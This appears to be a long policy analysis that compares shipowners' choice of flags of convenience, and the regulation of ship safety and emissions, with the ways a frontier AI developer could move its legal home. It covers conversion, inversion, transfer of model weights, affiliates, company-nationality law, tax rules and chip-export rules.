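The Tokyo group says its success in eliminating substandard shipping is proved by a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. This is weak evidence that the group's inspections caused the fall, because newer ships and better navigation equipment would also reduce both rates. Detention rates have not fallen everywhere. The Paris group's rate was 2.99% in 2019 and has been above 3.8% in each of the last four years. The Black Sea rate reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A higher rate can result from worse ships, stricter inspectors or better targeting of inspections.

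Inspection probably makes ships safer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these studies shows that port state control has removed the gap between the best and worst flags, and the current lists suggest that it hasn't.

### Classification societies, insurers and charterers

A ship also needs several private companies to accept it. Classification societies have a reason to be lenient because shipowners pay them, so port authorities grade them too. The Paris group uses a similar formula with a 2% yardstick and counts only detentions for which the society was partly responsible. In 2023–2025 the Norwegian-based society DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, while the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273. To stop owners from escaping repairs by switching between them, the leading societies have also agreed that the new society must make sure the owner completes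 any overdue work.

Most large ships buy liability insurance from P&I clubs, mutual associations in which shipowners insure one another. Twelve of these clubs form an International Group that covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs in the group share large claims, so each has an interest in keeping bad ships out, and cover usually depends on a ship staying in class with an approved classification society. The 1992 convention on oil pollution liability also requires tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil to have insurance or other financial security, and member states must require it of any such ship using their ports, whatever its flag. The Tokyo group has agreed to run an inspection campaign on certificates for this insurance, as the Paris group did earlier.

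Charterers, the companies that hire ships to carry cargo, also check ships themselves. Large oil companies have shared tanker inspection reports since 1993 through a programme called SIRE, and many mining and grain companies use the vetting firm RightShip. Charterers can be prosecuted if a ship they hire sinks. When the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, the oil company Total had chartered it and the Italian classification society RINA had certified it. French courts convicted Total, RINA, and the ship's owner and manager.

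These checks depend on one another. A ship that loses its class may lose its insurance, and then it can't get work from a careful charterer or enter a port that checks certificates. This is why the cost of delay and refusal in the flag-choice model can rise so steeply for an owner who picks a lax flag. But the checks work only on owners who want mainstream insurance and customers.

### Rules that ignore the flag

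Every large merchant ship has an IMO number, which stays with the hull from construction to scrapping. Port inspectors can therefore find a tanker's record even if it changes its name, owner and flag in one week. Sanctions lists also use these numbers. By the end of 2025 the European Union had listed almost 600 ships for their part in Russian trade, and none of them could get off the list by changing flag.

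Other rules apply to the company that manages a ship, which often stays the same when the flag changes. Since January 2026 the Tokyo group has published quarterly lists of high-performing and under-performing ship management companies. The lists put pressure on these companies, but a company can still try to escape it by transferring its ships to a new company with no record.

The United States went furthest in treating ships according to who owned or built them rather than their flag, although its purpose was to weaken China's shipping and shipbuilding industries, not to improve safety. From 14 October 2025 it charged Chinese owners and operators $50 per net ton for each voyage to the United States, up to five times a year for each ship. A company counted as Chinese if it was incorporated or headquartered in China, had a Chinese parent company, or was at least 25% owned by Chinese interests.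 Other owners of Chinese-built ships paid a lower fee, starting at $18 per net ton, with exemptions for smaller ships and ships arriving empty.

A Chinese company that owned a bulk carrier the size of the Piraeus family's, at 27,000 net tons, would have paid $1.35 million for each American voyage, more than a hundred times the yearly bill for a Marshall Islands registration. Changing the flag would not have reduced that charge. Leaving Hong Kong's register could therefore benefit only owners whose ties to China were mostly on paper, and not a shipping line run from Shanghai.

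The fees applied for less than four weeks. The United States suspended them on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and China suspended the fees it had imposed in return. The suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026. The fees are good evidence that a port state can write an ownership test and attach a heavy charge to it, but they were too brief to show much about how well such a test would work after years of corporate restructuring.

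### Ships that avoid the checks

Port state control covers only ships that call at a port. The Paris group's annual report warns that substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and so avoid inspection. A tanker can load oil at Primorsk, on Russia's Baltic coast, and sail to India past Finland, Denmark and France without entering any of their ports. Its owner can buy insurance from a Russian company, and if the cargo's buyer asks few questions, the flag's poor reputation does the owner little harm.

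Estimates of the shadow fleet's size range from several hundred tankers to well over a thousand, depending on the definition. Some of these ships have valid registrations with lax registries. Others fly false flags, meaning their registration, or the whole registry, is fraudulent. The IMO counted 529 falsely flagged ships in the year to April 2026.

Ships with fraudulent flags sometimes enter inspected ports. In 2025 Tokyo-region authorities carried out 43 inspections of ships claiming the flags of Aruba, Malawi or Sint Maarten. The Tokyo group now treats all three flags as fraudulent, and an IMO circular had made clear in May 2025 that Sint Maarten has no international registry. Only five of the inspections led to detention, though inspectors may not have known about the fraud at the time.

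Some flags that rarely appeared in the region a few years ago have also grown fast. Tokyo inspections of Gambian-flagged ships rose from none in 2023 to 53 in 2025, and 17 of the 53 ended in detention. For São Tomé and Príncipe, inspections rose from 17 to 140, with 29 detentions in 2025. A flag needs 30 inspections before it gets a grade, and by then the owners may have switched to another flag.

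In April 2026 the IMO produced non-binding guidelines on ship registration. They may help a small government that wants to supervise its registry properly and doesn't know how, but fraudsters who sell certificates for nonexistent registries have no reason to follow them.

Some governments have therefore started boarding tankers at sea, where a false flag protects the owner less than a valid flag from a lax registry. Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality, so the boarding state doesn't have to argue that it may refuse to recognise a valid flag. In September 2025 French forces boarded the *Boracay*, which had claimed Benin's flag, off western France. In December the United States seized the *Skipper* near Venezuela, and Guyana said the tanker had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag. France boarded another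 tanker, the *Grinch*, in the Mediterranean in January 2026 on suspicion of flying a false flag.

Boarding is expensive and risky, so governments can board only a small part of the fleet. Owners can also seek a flag state that will protect them. While the US Coast Guard was chasing the tanker *Bella 1* across the Atlantic, the crew painted a Russian flag on its side and Russia registered it under a new name, *Marinera*. American forces seized it anyway in January 2026, over Russia's protests.

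## How climate agreements treated ships that can change flag

A national climate target needs a rule for which ships' emissions count towards it. Negotiators looked for one in the 1990s, when industrialised countries were about to accept such targets and owners could already change a ship's flag cheaply. Those negotiations are the closest precedent for national AI pledges that have to cover companies able to move to another country.

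Unlike a power station, a ship burns much of its fuel on the high seas, so its emissions are hard to assign to a country. Two papers from the secretariat of the UN climate convention addressed this problem in June 1996. UNFCCC's *Methodological issues* (1996) listed eight options for allocating the emissions, and a companion paper, UNFCCC (1996), discussed each one for ships. The companion paper also noted that a ship may have its owner in one country, its registration in another, its manager in a third and its crew from a fourth.

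### The eight options of 1996

Suppose the Piraeus family's bulk carrier, flying the Marshall Islands flag, takes soybeans from Santos in Brazil to Rotterdam for a Swiss trading company. On the way it refuels at Las Palmas, in Spain. The eight options give very different answers about who is responsible for the voyage:

| Option | State that answers for the voyage | What would change the answer |
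|---|---|---|
| 1. No allocation | None | Nothing |
| 2. In proportion to national emissions | Every state, by its share of the world total | Nothing the owner does |
| 3. Where the fuel is sold | Spain | Refuelling elsewhere |
| 4a. Nationality of the shipping company | Marshall Islands, or Greece if the rule looks behind the company | Forming a new company |
| 4b. Registration | Marshall Islands | Changing flag |
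| 4c. Country of the operator | Greece | Hiring a manager in another country |
| 5. Ship's departure or destination | Brazil, the Netherlands or both | Adding a stop |
| 6. Cargo's departure or destination | Brazil, the Netherlands or both | Very little |
| 7. Owner of the cargo | Switzerland | Selling the cargo during the voyage |
| 8. Where the emissions occur | Each coastal state for its own waters, nobody for the high seas | Sailing further offshore |

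The secretariat mentioned only two of the changes in the last column, refuelling elsewhere and a change in the cargo's owner. The rest follow from how the options work.

Assigning ship emissions to the country where the fuel was sold was the option with the best data, and governments already counted road fuel this way. But a ship can refuel at any convenient port, and fuel could make up more than half of its operating costs, so a port that taxed it would probably lose business. The option would also have placed a heavy burden on countries with busy fuel ports. The Netherlands reported 35.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from ship fuel in 1990, equal to about a fifth of its domestic emissions.

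The secretariat thought that, of the three versions of option 4, only the one based on the company's nationality might let governments influence emissions. That is doubtful because shipowners form a separate company for each ship. If the rule considered only the registered company, an owner could choose the company's nationality as easily as a flag.

The secretariat found registration attractive because registers already collected some information about their ships, but it objected that flag states "often have little direct responsibility for" the ships' operations. It didn't discuss what would happen if owners changed flag. *Methodological issues* also suggested eight questions for comparing the options, such as whether a state could control the emissions and whether the method was fair. None concerned whether the polluter could choose the state.

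The secretariat marked options 5 to 8 as less practical because the data did not exist or some emissions would not be assigned to any country. The data problem turned out to be solvable for allocating emissions by a ship's route.

### What a flag rule would do with today's fleet

The international fleet burned 211 million tonnes of fuel in 2023, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025). At about 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel, it emitted roughly 665 million tonnes. If each flag state were responsible for emissions in proportion to its tonnage at the start of 2026, Liberia's share would be 117 million tonnes, Panama's 92 million and the Marshall Islands' 84 million, together about 44% of the total. The Marshall Islands' share would be about 2,000 tonnes per inhabitant.

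Tonnage is only a rough stand-in for emissions. The secretariat noted that sailing 25% faster can double a ship's fuel use, so a fast container ship emits much more per ton of capacity than a slow bulk carrier. An idle ship emits very little, whatever its tonnage.

Suppose the Marshall Islands accepted a cap on these emissions and charged shipowners $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide to stay within it. If the Piraeus family's ship burned 6,000 tonnes of fuel a year, it would emit about 19,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the family would owe $1.9 million. The family could avoid the charge by paying $750 in exit fees and joining a register in a state without a cap. The Marshall Islands would then report a fall of 19,000 tonnes, although the ship burned as much fuel as before.

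A rule that counted ships' emissions toward their flag state's total would reward a state for losing ships. Hong Kong, for example, could have reported a fall of roughly 14% in ship emissions in 2025, simply because owners left its register to avoid the planned American port fees.

In the 1990s many ships would have been outside the system from the start. According to the secretariat's figures for 1995, registers outside the climate convention, including those of Liberia and Cyprus, had more than a quarter of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

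### Kyoto and Paris left ship fuel out of national totals

Governments never agreed on an allocation, so in practice they kept option 1. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol passed the question to the IMO. Article 2.2, quoted in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, required industrialised countries to "pursue limitation or reduction" of emissions from ship fuel through that organisation. The European Union later left open the possibility of allocating the emissions, but one of its two main options was to continue without an allocation.

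National inventories still follow this approach. According to the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, a government estimates the emissions from fuel sold on its territory for international voyages but reports them separately from its national total. The Netherlands therefore reports the emissions from fuel that ships buy in Rotterdam for these voyages, but doesn't have to cut them to meet its target.

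The Paris Agreement does not name shipping, and few national pledges include international voyages. According to UNCTAD, parties are responsible for emissions from domestic shipping but not from international shipping.

Leaving international shipping emissions out of national targets meant that ships had no reason to change flag to avoid a target, but it also left no state answerable for the emissions. The secretariat had warned in 1996 that governments would still have to settle who was ultimately responsible, since the IMO is not a party to the climate convention. Emissions from international shipping grew by nearly 10% between 2012 and 2018, reaching almost 3% of the world total.

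### One rule for every flag

The IMO's rules on ship efficiency, which took effect in 2022, aim to cut emissions per unit of transport work by at least 40% between 2008 and 2030. Its Net-Zero Framework would go further by setting limits on fuel and charging ships that exceed them. In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved a draft of the framework, which would be added to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships.

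The draft covers most ships of at least 5,000 gross tons. It sets two targets for each ship's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, including emissions from producing the fuel. In 2028 the base target is 4% below the 2008 average of 93.3 grams per megajoule, and the stricter target is 17% below it. By 2035 they are 30% and 43% below. At the initial prices, a ship pays $380 for each tonne of emissions above the base target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets. It can also use credits from cleaner ships to cover emissions above the base target.

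If the family's ship used 6,000 tonnes of fuel of average 2008 quality in 2028, that fuel would contain about 240 million megajoules. The ship's emissions would exceed the base target by about 900 tonnes, which would cost $340,000, and the 2,900 tonnes between the two targets would cost another $290,000. The total of about $630,000 would be the same under the Greek, Liberian or Marshall Islands flag.

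Annex VI already binds 108 states with 97% of merchant tonnage, so an owner would have few flags outside it to choose from. Member states' ports could also apply the rules to ships from non-member states. Verification is weaker, because under the draft each ship reports its figures to its own flag state's administration, which issues the statement of compliance. An owner who wanted to understate emissions could look for a registry that checked fuel records carelessly, and a tanker that avoided ports with strict inspections would run little risk of a second check.

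A rule that covers ships of every flag also needs the consent of many states, including those that profit from registering ships. Amendments to Annex VI fail if a third of its member states object, or if the objecting states have at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Shipowners have registered just over half of the world fleet by deadweight in Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Singapore, so those four states could probably block an amendment on their own.

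So far opponents have not needed this veto, because the committee has not adopted the framework. In October 2025 the member states voted to adjourn the decision for a year, after the United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. In spring 2026 nearly 100 delegations spoke on the subject and the committee set up further working groups, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). The working group that met in November did not agree on a text. By then several delegations were arguing that Annex VI could not include any mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

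The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not vote on the framework. The meeting ended with a three-page outline. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General described the outline as "not agreed text". Large flag states had joined the opposition. The same article cites a Financial Times report that an American official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still backed the two targets and the fund that would receive the payments.

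Negotiators will work on a new legal text in April 2027. According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would later split in two. It also lets companies invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that companies could earn returns on these investments, and so profit from missing their targets. If that option survives, owners will be able to avoid the cost more easily by investing than by finding a lax registry.

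### A charge on voyages to European ports

The European Union acted without waiting for the IMO. Since January 2024, its Emissions Trading System has covered ships of at least 5,000 gross tons "no matter what flag they fly", according to *ETS Extension to maritime*, a page from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). Companies in the system surrender one allowance for each tonne they emit. The system counts all emissions from ships in European Economic Area ports (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and from voyages between those ports, and half the emissions from voyages that start or end outside the area.

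This is close to option 5, which the secretariat had marked as less practical. The EU solved the data problem by making ships that use its ports monitor and report their emissions from 2018. EMSA's *FAQ* confirms that changing flag does not affect this reporting. If a company repeatedly fails to surrender its allowances, port authorities can order its ships to leave.

The charge is now about €250 per tonne of diesel fuel, according to the ferry operators' association in MarineLink's *Interferry Concerned Over EU Emission Reg Delays* (2026). If the family's ship burns 500 tonnes between Santos and Rotterdam, the charge applies to half of that fuel and comes to about €62,500, even if the ship moves to Liberia's register.

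The owner might save money by changing the route. Suppose a container ship burns 2,000 tonnes of fuel between Singapore and Morocco and another 300 between Morocco and Rotterdam. On a direct voyage, the EU counts half of the 2,300 tonnes, or 1,150. If the ship stops in Morocco to transfer containers and a new voyage begins there, the EU counts half of the last 300 tonnes, or 150. The stop would save about €250,000 in allowances, before port costs and delay.

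EU law has rules to limit this. A stop counts as a port call only if the ship handles cargo or passengers, so stopping just to refuel doesn't start a new voyage. For container ships, the EU also ignores stops at listed transhipment ports, where ships exchange containers. Lloyd's Register's *Container transhipment ports* gives two of the criteria: the port must be less than 300 nautical miles from an EU port, and transhipment must exceed 65% of its container traffic. The European Commission listed Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt in 2023, according to ENGINE's *Extend ETS reach to 600 nautical miles to curb carbon tax evasion*. Container ships can still start a new voyage by stopping at a port just beyond the distance limit or below the traffic threshold.

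In March 2025 the Commission found no significant evidence of evasion and no general move of transhipment out of Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of Emissions Trading System to maritime sector shows no significant evidence* (2025). This was an early test, because companies had to surrender allowances for only 40% of their 2024 emissions, a share that rises to 100% for 2026. The campaign group Transport & Environment accepts in its briefing *No room for evasion* that the observed traffic changes don't prove evasion, but it expects the incentive to grow and wants the EU to list more ports.

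Shipowners can send their most efficient ships to Europe and use the others elsewhere, which lowers what they pay the EU for emissions without necessarily reducing the fleet's total. The International Chamber of Shipping wants an IMO rule to replace regional charges, so that owners don't pay twice for the same emissions. For now, the owner of a ship carrying soybeans from Santos pays the EU for half the voyage's emissions if the ship is going to Rotterdam and nothing if it is going to Shanghai.

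## How an AI developer could change its legal home

A ship has one entry in one register, so its owner can change its nationality in a single step. A frontier developer is usually a group of companies, with a parent and subsidiaries that employ staff, hold model weights or rent computers. Its owners could convert the parent into a company governed by another state's law, place the group under a new foreign parent, transfer the weights to a foreign subsidiary, or set up a separate affiliate to train the next model.

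### Four routes to a new home state

Conversion is the closest equivalent to changing a ship's flag. The company exchanges one state's company law for another's but remains the same legal person, so it keeps its contracts, staff, debts and model weights. Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, lets a corporation convert into a foreign company if the holders of a majority of the voting shares agree. Before 2022 it required unanimity. Shareholders of an unlisted company who object can ask a court to set a fair price for their shares, which the company must pay.

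The new state also has to accept the company. Since 2017, Singapore has accepted foreign companies that meet two of three size criteria: more than S$10 million in assets, more than S$10 million in revenue, and more than 50 employees. Any frontier developer would qualify. The registry takes up to about two months to decide.

Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas shows how fast a large company can change its legal home, at least within one country. A Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package on 30 January 2024. Tesla's shareholders approved the conversion on 13 June, and the company became a Texas corporation the same day without moving its factories.

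To add a foreign parent, the owners form a company in the new state and exchange their shares in the old parent for shares in the new one. The engineering group McDermott put a Panamanian company on top of its American business this way in the early 1980s to save tax. The old parent becomes a subsidiary but is still a company of the old state, with the same employees and contracts. Shareholders have to vote, and a listed company must also file a long disclosure document with the securities regulator. The process usually takes several months, and longer if the developer is merging with another business and needs clearance from competition authorities.

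Transferring the weights is easier, because the board can usually approve it without a shareholder vote. The parent sells or licenses the weights to a subsidiary in the new state, which then releases the model in its own name. The weights can stay on the same servers. Tax is the main expense. The subsidiary has to pay what an unrelated buyer would, and if an American parent transfers the weights in exchange for shares, US law taxes the parent as though it were receiving royalties every year. Either way, the group has to value a model that has no open market, and tax authorities often dispute such valuations.

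US export law is a smaller obstacle to such a transfer than it might have been. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule of 19 November 2026 removed the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sanctions and other export rules can still stop particular transfers.

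Founding an affiliate is the fastest route, since in many states the paperwork takes a few days. The affiliate raises money, buys research services from the old company, rents computers and trains the next model. The old company's legal home doesn't change, and its existing models still count as that state's. The founders and investors can own the affiliate directly, so that the two companies have the same owners but neither is the other's parent.

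An affiliate would matter particularly if rules covered large AI companies instead of individual models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They have good reason to recommend this, since a model's training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. They suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. But a developer could avoid that trigger by dividing its work between affiliates, unless the law adds together the spending of companies under common control. If the trigger were $1 billion a year, a developer that spends $1.6 billion could split the work equally between two companies, and each would fall below the trigger at $800 million.

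### How the law decides a company's nationality

The leading international case on company nationality is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company was formed in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, who Belgium said were mostly Belgian. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one because the injury was to the company, and the company was Canadian. It explained that, under the traditional rule, a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it has its registered office.

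In *Barcelona Traction*, the Court said that no absolute test of "genuine connection" had found general acceptance for companies, and it saw no analogy with *Nottebohm*. But it also pointed out that the company had kept its registered office, accounts and share register in Canada for more than fifty years and had held board meetings there for many years. It did not have to decide what would happen to a company with no tie to its home state except incorporation. Lawyers often cite the case for the view that incorporation alone is enough, which goes a little further than the judgment.

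Some legal systems instead go by a company's real seat, the place from which its managers run it. German courts traditionally did this. Similarly, a European company, or SE, a corporate form created by EU law, must have its head office in the member state where it is registered. For ordinary companies, though, EU law has weakened the real-seat approach. In the 2017 *Polbud* case, a Polish company wanted to move its registered office to Luxembourg, and the EU's highest court held that freedom of establishment protected the move even if the company's head office stayed in Poland. A company therefore has a right to move its registered office to another member state without moving its head office, provided that it meets the new state's conditions for forming a company.

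A third approach looks at who controls the company. Governments mostly use it as an exception when relying on the place of incorporation gives a result they can't accept, above all in wartime. In 1916 Britain's highest court considered the Continental Tyre company, which was incorporated in England but had German owners for all but one of its shares. The court held that such a company could count as an enemy if the people controlling it were enemies.

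The International Law Commission combined the three approaches in its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection. Article 9 begins with the state of incorporation. A different state takes its place only if all of these conditions hold:

- nationals of another state or states control the company;
- the company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation;
- its seat of management and its financial control are both in one other state, which then becomes the state of nationality.

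This exception would cover the simplest kind of shell company, but a developer could easily avoid it. If its managers work in California and the investors who control its money are in Abu Dhabi, the seat of management and the financial control are in different states, so the exception does not apply. The company then keeps the nationality of the state where it chose to incorporate. The Commission wrote the article to determine which state may bring a claim for a company, and had no reason to consider companies looking for lenient rules.

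### The American tax rule against inversions

Tax authorities have had to deal with companies that do shop for a legal home. When American companies began moving their parents to Bermuda and similar places in large numbers, Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code. It applies when a foreign company takes over substantially all of an American company's assets, which includes a conversion, and the result depends on how much of the new foreign company the old shareholders own:

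- **80% or more.** The United States treats the new company as American for tax purposes.
- **At least 60% but less than 80%.** It accepts the company as foreign, but for ten years the American part of the group can't use losses and most credits to reduce tax on certain gains from the move.
- **Less than 60%.** The section does not apply.

Suppose an American developer worth $400 billion merges with a foreign company under a new parent abroad. If the foreign company is worth $100 billion, the developer's shareholders get exactly 80% of the new parent, so it still counts as American for tax. They get 67% if the partner is worth $200 billion and 57% if it is worth $300 billion. Their share falls below 60% only if the partner is worth more than $267 billion. If the developer converts without a partner, its shareholders keep 100%.

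An exception applies to a group with substantial business activities in the new parent's country, which the Treasury defines as at least 25% of each of the group's employees (by number and by pay), assets and income. A developer with 3,000 employees would need at least 750 of them there, which is much closer to relocating fully than to moving only on paper.

The rule would do less to keep a developer from leaving than these thresholds suggest. It removes the tax advantage of moving, but a developer that wanted a lenient safety pledge would not be moving for tax reasons. At 80% or more, the company keeps paying American tax as before. Its American shareholders also avoid the tax on gains that they can face when they exchange their shares for those of a parent that the tax code accepts as foreign. So the conversion might add almost no tax. A pledge rule based on incorporation would still count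 the company as foreign, even though the tax code treats it as American.

### Investment treaties and the meaning of "substantial"

Investment treaties let companies from one state sue the government of another, so owners have a reason to form a company in a state with a good treaty. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), Ukrainians owned 99% of a Lithuanian company that sued Ukraine under its treaty with Lithuania. The arbitrators let the case go ahead because the treaty defined a Lithuanian investor by where it was incorporated and set no ownership requirement.

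Many treaties now contain a "denial of benefits" clause to prevent this. The host state may refuse the treaty's protection if outsiders own or control the company and it has no substantial business activities in the state where it was formed. *Pac Rim Cayman v. El Salvador* applied such a clause to a company that had changed its legal home. A Canadian mining group moved one of its holding companies from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in December 2007, and the company later sued El Salvador under a trade agreement with the United States. In 2012 the tribunal ruled that El Salvador could deny it the treaty's benefits, because the company had no staff or office in Nevada and did no real business there.

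A company may not need much business in a state to meet a "substantial business activities" test. In *Amto v. Ukraine* (2008), a Latvian company satisfied a similar clause in the Energy Charter Treaty with a rented office and a small permanent staff. The tribunal held that "substantial" meant real rather than merely formal, and that the size of the business was not decisive. American tax law would require a developer with 3,000 employees to put 750 of them in the new state. Under the *Amto* reading, perhaps half a dozen would be enough. If a government copied the words "substantial business activities" into an AI agreement without a number, whoever interpreted the agreement would decide how much business was required.

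The tax rule in Section 7874 assigns the company back to the United States, but a denial clause doesn't assign it to any state. El Salvador's refusal took away the protection Pac Rim Cayman had gained from its Nevada home, but did not make it a Canadian company under any treaty. If states merely refused to recognise a developer's new home, the developer might not be covered by any state's pledge, much as a ship becomes stateless when no state recognises its flag.

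### Headquarters and ultimate parents in US chip controls

The United States limits China's access to advanced AI chips, at first mainly through rules based on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could avoid those rules by having a subsidiary in another country buy the chips. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has therefore also depended on where the company is based. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, confirms that exporters need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer itself is located.

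Renting chips was still possible. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without leaving Beijing. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, mostly closes this route. Suppliers now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence.

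The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, far too few to train a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, because these count together, according to Morrison Foerster.

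The same rule uses the headquarters test to favour American companies. It requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting. An American developer that moved its real headquarters to Singapore would make it harder for its Malaysian subsidiary to get chips. If it changed only its place of incorporation, it would probably keep the exemption, since "headquarters" ordinarily means where the senior managers work.

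Either a headquarters or an ultimate parent in China is enough to trigger the restriction, so a Chinese company has to move both to escape it. In its due diligence guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells sellers to examine a customer's ownership and date of incorporation, and gives incorporation after October 2022 as an example of what to look for. The first major chip controls date from that month, so a company formed later might exist only to get around them.

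The test is limited because it depends on tracing ownership through several countries and on the seller's knowledge. It also does not cover a foreign company in which a restricted company merely has a large stake. A separate rule of September 2025 would cover some of these companies, because it applies American restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by certain listed ones. The government suspended that rule within six weeks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

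### An invented developer converts to a company of state E

Tern is an invented AI developer. Its parent company, managers, 3,000 employees and controlling investors are in state A. It stores its weights in state B, trains its models in state C and sells to customers in state D. Tern's shareholders then vote to convert the parent into a company of state E, where it has only a registered address. For the tax and chip tests, state A is the United States.

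| Test | Before | After | What else would make the answer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | A | E | Nothing more |
| Real seat of management | A | A | Moving the senior managers |
| Control by owners | A | A | Selling control to investors from E |
| 2006 draft article on companies | A | A | Some real business in E |
| US tax rule on inversions | A | A | 25% of staff, assets and income in E |
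| Investment treaty with a denial clause | A | E, or none if the host state objects | Some real business in E |
| US chip controls | A | A | Moving the headquarters |
| Location of the weights | B | B | Moving the files |
| Location of training | C | C | Training the next model in E |
| Location of customers | D | D | Leaving D's market for E's |

The conversion changes the result of the incorporation test but not of most others, although Tern could change several of those with modest effort. Under the 2006 article, a real office in E with a few dozen staff might be enough. The real-seat test looks harder to get around, but it depends on where perhaps ten people work, and they could move to E while the other 2,990 stayed in A.

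If Tern adds a parent in E instead of converting, the company that employs the researchers remains a company of A, and its owner is a company of E. A pledge covering "developers incorporated in A" would still cover Tern, but one covering "groups whose parent is incorporated in A" would not.

An affiliate can avoid more of these tests. Suppose Tern's investors found a company in E, own it directly, hire a chief executive there, and pay Tern's researchers in A to design its next model under contract. The new company has its incorporation, its seat and arguably its headquarters in E, and it has no parent company. Of the table's tests of the company itself, only control by owners would still clearly place it in A. The researchers are also in A, but none of the tests covers contractors.

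### AI companies that have changed their home state

The best-known AI developer to move is Butterfly Effect, the maker of Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports for a user. The company began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The management and much of the work moved too, so the change was not only on paper. A few months earlier, the American venture capital firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment in the company, and the US Treasury had looked into whether this broke its limits on investing in Chinese AI. Being Singaporean would make it easier to get foreign investment and customers.

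Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly afterwards, although Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". In spring 2026 Beijing blocked the purchase on national security grounds. Meta was American and Manus was Singaporean by both incorporation and headquarters, yet China could still force them to separate.

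The separation took months. Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Early investors, including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 11 August Manus announced its return to independent operation and told some users it would delete the data they had generated since Meta bought the company.

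Langdock replaced its American parent company with a German one. The Berlin start-up gives businesses access to AI models, mostly built by other companies. In June 2026 it emerged that an American company, Langdock Inc., owned all of it. Steiger (2026), in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*, reports that by September the founders had taken over a German shelf company, an SE, renamed it Langdock Holding, and used it to buy the operating company from the American parent. Langdock says that founders and employees living in Europe hold 80% of the shares, but two trust companies hold at least some of the shares on behalf of others, and Steiger could not establish who the ultimate owners were.

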